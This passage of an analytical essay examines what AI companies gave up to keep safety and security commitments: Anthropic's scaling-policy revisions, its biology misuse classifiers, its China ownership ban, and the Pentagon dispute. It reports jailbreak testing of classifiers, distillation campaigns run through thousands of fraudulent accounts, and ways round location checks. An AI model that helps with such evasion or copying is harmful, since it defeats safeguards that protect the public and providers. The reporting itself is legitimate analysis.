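Critics singled out OpenAI's exit when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but of the four, only Anthropic's original emergency clause has tighter conditions. The weakness of OpenAI's exit is that its conditions get easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous. If one company has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model adds less risk than the first. And if that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can easily stay more protective.

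A careful company might want this kind of exit as much as a careless one, because stopping alone may do little good if a less scrupulous rival carries on, so the exits are poor evidence about motives. But they let the promises lapse when they would be most expensive to keep, much as Reiter's account of governments would predict.

### Version 3 of the RSP

Anthropic also loosened its policy through smaller edits. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a more general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. On May 14, 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to hold against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under that standard. Anthropic justified the security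 change by saying that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old requirement.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026. Until then, Anthropic had publicly promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Protecting models from theft by the most capable states,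 for example, became an industry recommendation.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards as a minimum. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers an extremely capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must analyze those rivals and get approval from both its board and the Trust.

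The company's main reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic (2026) adds that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, which ambiguous results could not do. It also cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

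Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very expensive halt, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Dropping the requirement to halt might therefore lead Anthropic to assess risks more honestly.

These arguments are respectable, but Anthropic could have made the main one in 2023, when it ruled out rivals' behavior as an excuse. It also admitted that the situation it feared, having to stop while others went ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew the promise before the promise required it to stop, so outsiders never learned whether the company would have done so.

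Critics mostly object that Anthropic broke its promise, and some of them agree with the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until the rule got in its way. But he argues that people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic benefited from that. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Habryka thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but that it should still be held to account. Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a skeptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy stated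 its lines clearly, not that they would never change.

In Anthropic's defense, the promise had been conditional since October 2024, when the company added an exit. Williams and Freund say this is partly why the change worries them less than it worries others, but they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was reckless. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold.

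Schelling's house buyer shows what went wrong. His $5,000 forfeit holds him to a price of $16,000 because the house is worth only $20,000 to him. If it were worth $30,000, he could pay $24,000 plus the forfeit and still be $1,000 ahead. Anthropic was earning roughly $100 million a year in late 2023 and put its annual rate at $14 billion in February 2026, so a pause would have put about 140 times as much revenue at risk. Rivals were also closer behind, so customers could leave more easily. The penalty for breaking the promise was embarrassment, some distrust and criticism from opponents such as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who was still using the change against the company that autumn. There is no reason to expect such a penalty to grow in proportion to revenue.

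Laws can set penalties that don't depend on reputation. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Anthropic and OpenAI also explain how they comply with such laws in documents separate from their voluntary promises, which presumably makes it harder for a regulator to hold them to those promises. When OpenAI announced its compliance document, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires.

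### A promise that depends on rivals

A company that would lose too much by stopping alone can promise to stop when the others do. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, proposes such promises for any measure that would help if every leading company took it but would be costly and ineffective for one company alone. Each company would commit to acting once it was assured that all the others would too, and would explain how they could give it that assurance.

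Suppose a lab would lose $500 million by pausing alone, because its customers would move to competitors, but only $100 million if its competitors paused too. The lab values the reduced danger at $300 million if everyone pauses and at nothing if it pauses alone. It would lose $500 million by keeping an unconditional promise to pause while competitors carried on, so outsiders should expect it to find a way out. It would gain a net $200 million by keeping a promise to pause only if competitors did, provided it could quickly detect cheating and resume.

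Version 3 contains promises of this type. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with an extremely capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their safeguards and to delay its own work until it can. "Extremely capable" means roughly that the model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building such a model, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If a rival merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

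These promises lack the second half of AI Lab Watch's proposal. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions apply. It also doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy it, so a rival that wanted to trigger the promise would have to guess what to show. The condition also gives every competitor a veto, and some companies just behind the leaders would probably treat a pause as their chance to catch up. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the latest version still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

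A conditional promise is weak evidence of good faith at first, because a lab that expects at least one rival to refuse can sign without expecting to give anything up. The promise becomes stronger evidence if the lab helps to meet the condition, for example by paying for inspectors or opening its records to competitors, because a lab that was counting on failure would avoid those steps.

### What the biology safeguards cost

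Anthropic acted on one part of its 2023 promise when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Before the release, it had people try to write plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

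The main safeguard against dangerous users was a set of misuse classifiers, separate AI systems that check what goes into and comes out of the model. Anthropic's researchers had described the method in January 2025. They write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, have a language model generate thousands of examples of each, and train the classifiers on those examples. One classifier reads the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it. In a test with 10,000 attempts to trick the model, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

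Filters like this block far more innocent people than dangerous ones, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose one conversation in a million is a real attempt to build a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking one harmless conversation in a thousand. Out of 100 million conversations, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Anthropic could make the classifier stricter to catch four more, but if false alarms doubled, it would also block another 100,000 harmless conversations. No setting avoids the problem, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about how a virus evades immunity.

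An early prototype resisted more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic couldn't have sold it. Anthropic has published figures showing how much it reduced these refusals in later versions.

| Version | Extra computing | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 23.7% | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| January 2026 | About 1% | The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests |

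Most of the saving came from a low-compute first check that reads the model's internal activity, so that the more compute-intensive classifier examines only suspicious exchanges. These are research results, and the classifiers cost more in practice. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that they came close to 5% of the cost of running some models and cut into Anthropic's margins.

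The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. If life scientists account for one conversation in 200 and receive all the false alarms, an average of 0.05% means the filter blocks a tenth of their harmless conversations. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have complained on its public issue tracker about blocks on routine analysis of genetic data. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flagged normal content and let affected users continue with an older, less capable model. It said it had cut false alarms tenfold since first describing the classifiers and by half since May.

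Anthropic can win back some of this business by exempting customers it trusts. The 2023 policy already allowed vetted cancer researchers to be given access to otherwise dangerous biological abilities. From September 2025, companies in biological research could ask their account managers to add them to an exemption list, and version 3 keeps such exemptions. OpenAI announced a similar program for life scientists with GPT-5 in August 2025. These programs reduce the revenue lost to the filters, but a scientist at a large drug company will find it easier to get an exemption than one working alone.

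A competitor without filters could offer lower prices and fewer refusals. In the same essay, Amodei warned that companies might drop their classifiers for this reason, since nothing required them to keep them. In February 2025, he said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown no blocks at all in Anthropic's tests on bioweapons information. Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok chatbot in 2023 with a promise to answer questions that most other systems rejected. The promise was meant to advertise Grok's irreverence rather than help with biology, and xAI later added filters for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI introduced biology safeguards in July 2025, two months after Anthropic, so any advantage that Anthropic's largest competitor had from not using such filters was brief, at least in this field.

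That also weakens the filters as a sign of unusual concern for safety. A company that cared only about profit would still fear the lawsuits and regulation that would follow an attack planned with its product. The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it adopted them first, when it could have argued that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Its published policy probably helped by making it embarrassing to release the model without the safeguards, which is how tying hands is supposed to work.

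Anthropic pays for the filters over time, and so far it has kept paying. It went further in late 2026, when it paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. But Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards as having come "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and said it rewrote the policy partly because later levels could cost much more. It withdrew the promise to stop, which had no obvious limit on its cost, but kept the safeguards because it knew what they cost and could reduce that amount.

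### Character.AI gives up its teenage users

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, acted under much heavier pressure. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours of it a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that minors made up less than 10% of users and that he expected some of them to leave. The company was on course to earn about $50 million a year by the end of 2025. If minors brought in no more per person than adults, the ban put less than $5 million a year at risk, plus whatever those minors would have spent as adults.

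Continuing as before looked worse for Character.AI. Megan Garcia had sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. A federal judge refused to dismiss her case in May 2025, and more families sued that September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating companion chatbots, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before the announcement. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

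Almost any company in that position would have given up its teenage users, so the decision is poor evidence that Character.AI cared about their welfare. But it may be harder to reverse than Anthropic's promise to pause. If Character.AI quietly let minors back in and another child came to harm, the family's lawyers could use the company's 2025 announcement to show that it knew about the danger.

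## 2024 to 2026: cutting off China and Chinese-owned companies

AI companies refuse customers because of where they are, as well as because of what they ask, which the companies screen with misuse classifiers. In September 2025, Anthropic also began refusing some customers because of who owns them.

### Blocking by location

The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not officially offer it in China. But until mid-2024, Chinese programmers could build products on OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to them. On June 24, 2024, OpenAI told users by email that it would block this access from July 9. Shi (2024) reports in *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* that OpenAI supported 188 countries and regions at the time, and that the block affected mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao.

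OpenAI said it was taking "additional steps" against traffic from places it didn't support, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that OpenAI gave no specific reason. The company probably gave up little revenue. Chinese customers of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, were exempt, according to Liu's *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China*. Microsoft had the right to sell OpenAI's models itself and reportedly passed about a fifth of that revenue to OpenAI, so OpenAI probably still earned something from Chinese companies that switched to Azure.

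Location blocks are also easy to get around. Before the 2024 block, Chinese users were already reaching ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, or through other companies' apps, and developers sent their requests through servers abroad, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. A large company could more simply set up a subsidiary in Singapore, which would pass a location check because Singapore was a supported country.

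### Anthropic's ownership rule

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic tried to stop companies from using subsidiaries to get around its existing ban on serving China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of a place where Claude isn't available, wherever that organization operates. This includes any entity in which companies headquartered in such places own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore firm that wholly owns a London software studio, the studio can't use Claude.

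The rule depends on where the parent company is headquartered, not on its shareholders' nationality. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, says global investors hold most of its shares, but its foreign subsidiaries still count as Chinese. The announcement gives majority ownership as only one example of control, so Anthropic could also refuse a company that a Chinese owner controls with a smaller stake.

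Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that their employees can't easily resist, whatever country they work in. A subsidiary with access to Claude could therefore end up building tools for the Chinese military. Anthropic also gave a commercial reason, which was that the subsidiary could train its own model on Claude's outputs (distillation) and then compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

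In the announcement, Anthropic named only China and did not mention customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the policy also applied to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and that it covered those cloud customers (*Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, 2025). The policy could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, three of China's largest technology companies.

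Anthropic's ownership test was new, but OpenAI had already blocked China the year before. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) incorrectly called Anthropic's policy the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

### What the rule cost

The executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would reduce global revenue by "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In a February 2026 statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars, and in October 2026 he still listed the decision among the company's sacrifices. Neither the executive nor Amodei said what period the figure covered.

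If the executive meant $100 million to $300 million a year, Anthropic gave up roughly 2 to 5% of its revenue, which was then about $1.4 billion a quarter. Google risked a much smaller share over Project Maven, at most 0.2%. Amodei's higher figure may simply reflect Anthropic's growth. In February 2026 the company said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and the same share of that would be about $250 million to $750 million.

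The full cost could be higher, because Chinese technology companies now spend heavily on AI. By June 2026, ByteDance alone was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). The estimate probably also leaves out lost revenue from Western companies with staff in places Anthropic doesn't serve. JPMorgan, for example, took Claude off its list of approved tools in Hong Kong because of Anthropic's licensing terms, according to *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026).

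Other omissions make the net cost lower. Anthropic was short of computing power in the summer of 2025, and a week before the ownership rule it began limiting how much its paying subscribers could use Claude each week. Turning Chinese companies away freed some capacity for other customers, whose spending may have replaced part of the lost sales, as happened for the two labs in the earlier computing shortage. Anthropic could also easily afford the loss. It had more than 300,000 business customers, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), and two days before the rule it had announced $13 billion in new investment, more than 40 times the top of the estimated range.

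The estimate also assumes that the customers really left, and many of them didn't.

### Customers who stayed

Osawa wrote in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* in April 2026 that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because businesses there, including big technology companies, got around its restrictions. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* relays a July *Financial Times* report that the Chinese payments company Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network linked to its Singapore business. According to the same report, ByteDance didn't provide access itself, but that year it began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* also describes a busy resale market.

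Anthropic was therefore still collecting some of the revenue it said it had given up. It has since made the rule harder to evade. In April 2026 it began asking some customers for a government ID and a photograph of themselves, and one Beijing founder told Osawa that he lost access to Claude Code the same week. By July it was working to close the routes through subsidiaries and cloud providers. *WIRED*'s *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reported that people in China could generally use ChatGPT with a VPN and a foreign phone number, while Anthropic often suspended users who took the same precautions.

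The checks are still imperfect, both in whom they block and in whom they let through. Anthropic updated its policy again on November 12, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected reports from users with Chinese passports. Some had lost accounts they had paid for, in one case after passing an earlier check, while others had kept theirs. The rule is based on residence and ownership, not nationality, so some of those who lost access may have been eligible.

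This enforcement is better evidence than the original announcement. A company that only wanted credit for a tough policy could have announced it and then let banned customers keep paying, as Anthropic largely did for the first seven months, intentionally or not. Each later check cost Anthropic sales and annoyed users, and most got far less publicity than the original rule. In Quek's terms, these were installment costs, and they were growing. By then, though, Anthropic also had a stronger commercial reason to keep banned customers out.

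### Copying Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. It said they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, according to a report republished by Euronext, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, this time involving almost 25,000 accounts.

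| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, and to find answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Targeted coding and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |
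| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Ran from April 22 to June 5, 2026, at an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day |

Anthropic said it had traced the first three campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Alibaba did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the letter.

Training on another model's outputs is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and a successful copy could take customers from Anthropic anywhere in the world. The ownership rule paid for itself if it prevented copying that would have cost Anthropic more than the 2 to 5% of sales it gave up. A company that cared only about profit might have adopted the rule for that reason.

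But the rule doesn't fit that purpose well. It excludes Chinese-owned banks and game studios that have no plans to train a model, and Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude's outputs to build competing models. A company worried only about copying could have looked for the typical pattern of thousands of near-identical requests across many accounts, all targeting one ability, as Anthropic does too. The rule also didn't stop developers who were willing to use fake accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 of them at once, and Alibaba's alleged campaign began seven months after the rule.

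OpenAI also feared distillation. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and harvested its models' outputs. Yet Chinese companies could still buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft. Fear of distillation therefore explains part of Anthropic's decision, but it does not seem to have been enough to make every company give up its Chinese customers.

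### The law and Washington

Legal risk is a weaker explanation. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the methods that Ant and ByteDance used broke Anthropic's terms of service but no US or Chinese rules. The Biden administration had written controls on China's access to AI models and cloud computing, but the Trump administration rescinded them in 2025, days before they were due to take effect. In June 2026, US export controls still did not cover distillation through fake accounts (Osmonbekov, 2026). Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, was promoting a bill to extend the controls to technology that foreigners use over the internet.

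Anthropic's ownership test is one of the clearest cases of a company giving up revenue voluntarily, because it went well beyond what the government required even at its strictest. Anthropic may have expected the law to become stricter. Later in September 2025, the Commerce Department applied its own 50% ownership test to subsidiaries of companies on its trade blacklists, but that test would have caught far fewer companies than Anthropic's. The department suspended it that November for a year during a truce with China.

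Politics is a better explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China. Anthropic also repeated its support for strong export controls when it announced the rule. A company that asks the government to stop Nvidia selling chips to China looks more consistent if it stops selling to Chinese companies itself. The executive also told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic expected to lose business to rivals but felt it had to show that the problem was significant. Anthropic was therefore partly seeking attention, as OpenAI was with GPT-2. Chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a skeptic could treat the lost revenue as a lobbying expense.

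The timing suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to please the White House. The administration had imposed almost no new controls on China because Trump wanted a meeting with President Xi Jinping, and in August 2025 it had agreed to let Nvidia resume some chip sales there. Anthropic's position was more popular with members of Congress who wanted a harder line. When Amodei brought up the lost revenue in February 2026, he was in a dispute with the Pentagon and wanted to show that his company took national security seriously, but that doesn't mean he had planned to use it this way five months earlier.

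The rule is still not strong evidence that Anthropic cares about safety in general. It is better evidence that Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, which the executive gave as the purpose. Amodei believes the two aims go together. Someone who thinks racing China makes AI more dangerous could accept that the sacrifice was sincere and still consider it a mistake.

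### Microsoft keeps selling

OpenAI and Google already left China off their lists of supported countries, but neither is known to have copied the ownership test. The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft’s biggest AI customer* explains that Microsoft sets its own policy on China because of its partnership with OpenAI, and sells OpenAI's GPT models there although OpenAI itself declines to. Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models in China.

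ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's largest AI customer in recent years, and Ant, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan also buy a lot. The Standard's *Microsoft powers ByteDance and other Chinese tech giants with AI models* reports that most of their spending supports business outside China. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes this kind of customer. An Ant spokesperson said the company's core products run on its own models.

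Microsoft's AI revenue in China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after growing 400% the year before. That growth came before the ownership rule existed, so it did not come from Anthropic's former customers. The comparison still helps show what an indifferent company would have done. Microsoft operated under the same American laws and chose to keep the revenue, so leaving was not obviously the profitable choice.

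The comparison is imperfect because the two companies have different commercial interests. Microsoft earns money from software, cloud services and much else, and it has multinational customers with offices in China. Anthropic's business depends almost entirely on having better models than its competitors, so copying would hurt it more, and it had no official business in mainland China to lose. If Anthropic cared only about profit, it would have had more reason to leave than Microsoft did, though probably not enough to exclude every Chinese-owned company worldwide.

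### Whether bans speed up substitutes

The usual objection to such bans is that they help the companies they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can't buy an American model will buy a Chinese one. The Chinese developer then has more revenue and more users to learn from, so it improves faster and can eventually sell its models abroad. When OpenAI announced its 2024 block, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu AI immediately invited OpenAI's customers to switch to their products. The state newspaper *China Daily* made the general argument on the day the block began. Zhang (2024), in *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, conceded that some Chinese start-ups would suffer but thought the block might push them to innovate.

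Chinese models have since become much more popular. In one week of June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to *Fortune* (2026). Bans on Chinese customers can't be the main reason, because the models were also popular in many developing countries, where buyers liked their combination of price and performance. *Fortune* suggested that China's drive for self-sufficiency might look wiser after the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models that month. Foreign customers could see from that restriction that they might lose access to an American model overnight, and they could conclude the same from a company's own ban.

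Anthropic replied to a version of this objection in its February 2026 disclosure. It argued that people are wrong to see rapid Chinese progress as proof that export controls fail, because much of that progress depends on abilities taken from American models. It added that copying on that scale requires advanced chips, so restricting access to them also limits the copying.

This reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic showed that Chinese developers made a large effort to copy Claude, but it published no evidence of how much this improved their models. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February disclosure, which seems too few to explain much of its success. The reply also defends controls on chips rather than bans on customers. If Chinese developers do depend on Claude, a ban would slow them down, but only if Anthropic could enforce it.

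The ownership rule has probably neither helped nor hurt Chinese AI much. Chinese developers already had their home market largely to themselves, because their government blocks American chatbots. Chinese subsidiaries abroad lost Claude but could still buy GPT models from Microsoft, so the rule didn't force them to use Chinese models. When Anthropic introduced the rule, The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* predicted that it would have little effect inside China until American developers could train on far more computing power than Chinese chips allow.

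Some Chinese companies have started cutting themselves off. Alibaba told its employees in mid-2026 to stop using Claude Code and delete Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. This followed reports that Claude Code contained hidden code that could flag users based in China or linked to a Chinese AI lab. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, called it an experiment from March meant to stop account abuse. A hidden check may catch more violators than an open one, but this one also gave Alibaba a security reason to stop its engineers from using an American product.

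### China in the share prospectus

Anthropic had to describe these problems to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in the filing, so it is harder to exaggerate there than in an interview. But companies also use the risk section to protect themselves by listing everything that might go wrong.

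According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic said the US government might restrict AI companies from serving customers linked to China, which would shrink Anthropic's market, and Beijing might limit the use of American models in return. Anthropic also said that competitors in countries with lighter regulation might move faster, and that other companies might distill Claude and sell something similar for less, without its safeguards. It repeated its claim that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets in September 2025, with a few successes. Zhou points out that this is the company's own account and finds the tone of the whole section adversarial.

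Anthropic warned that Washington might soon forbid sales to Chinese-owned companies. If that happens, Anthropic's ownership rule will have cost it only the sales it would have made before the law changed, so the long-term cost is smaller than it looks. Anthropic also warned that regulators might act and customers might leave if it failed, or seemed to fail, to keep foreign governments away from its technology. It admitted that third parties had got around its controls and that it had reported some of its own failures to comply with export rules. By late 2026, strict enforcement was therefore protecting Anthropic from legal trouble, even though the law had not required the original ban.

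### Money from the Gulf

Seven weeks before it cut off Chinese-owned companies, Anthropic had decided to take money from other authoritarian states. In July 2025, *WIRED* published a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anthropic had been stricter in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company. CNBC reported then that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

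Amodei wrote that the investments would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was not thrilled about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also predicted that people would accuse the company of hypocrisy.

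Amodei's distinction between taking investors' money and giving them access to the technology makes the two decisions compatible. Anthropic had opposed building huge data centers in the Gulf because they could give authoritarian governments control over a technology with military uses. An investor who only owns shares gets profits but no chips or models, whereas a Chinese subsidiary with a Claude account can use the model. Amodei admitted that the distinction might be hard to maintain, since investors gain soft power when a company hopes they will invest again. He proposed that Anthropic take what money it could get without conditions and refuse if the investors asked for more in return.

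Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on September 2, 2025, two days before the ownership rule. In February 2026, MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round.

The memo is unusually good evidence because Amodei wrote it for employees rather than the public. In it, he weighs a principle against the cost of keeping it and chooses the money. He reasons that a company that falls behind loses its influence, which is much the same reason Anthropic later gave for dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic accepted a loss of perhaps $300 million a year over China but would not forgo investment worth billions. It may have treated the two cases differently because owning shares in the company is different from using its model, but an outsider can't rule out that the amount of money was the reason.

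Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic barred institutional investors from mainland China and Hong Kong from its public share offering in November 2026. This does not settle whether Anthropic means what it says about national security. Several banks said they were refusing orders from these investors because of US rules on defense technology, and banks had done the same when SpaceX sold shares. Demand for Anthropic's shares was also about six times the supply, so turning these investors away cost the company almost nothing.

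## February 2026 onwards: refusing the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove two limits from its terms for military customers. Anthropic kept them, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from federal agencies and from every company that supplies the armed forces.

### The demand and the refusal

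American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

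In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

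Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or anyone connected to it, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered on February 26 in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

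About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### What the label meant for other companies

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law behind it. A 2010 statute lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them through its products. It does not let him forbid contractors to deal with that supplier in the rest of their business. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic and supplied the military, so the ban could have been disastrous for the company, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at the time.

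The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. Amodei wrote the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covered Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On that reading, an aircraft manufacturer could keep using Claude for its payroll but not for a targeting system it was building for the Air Force.

The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on March 9.

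### OpenAI's agreement

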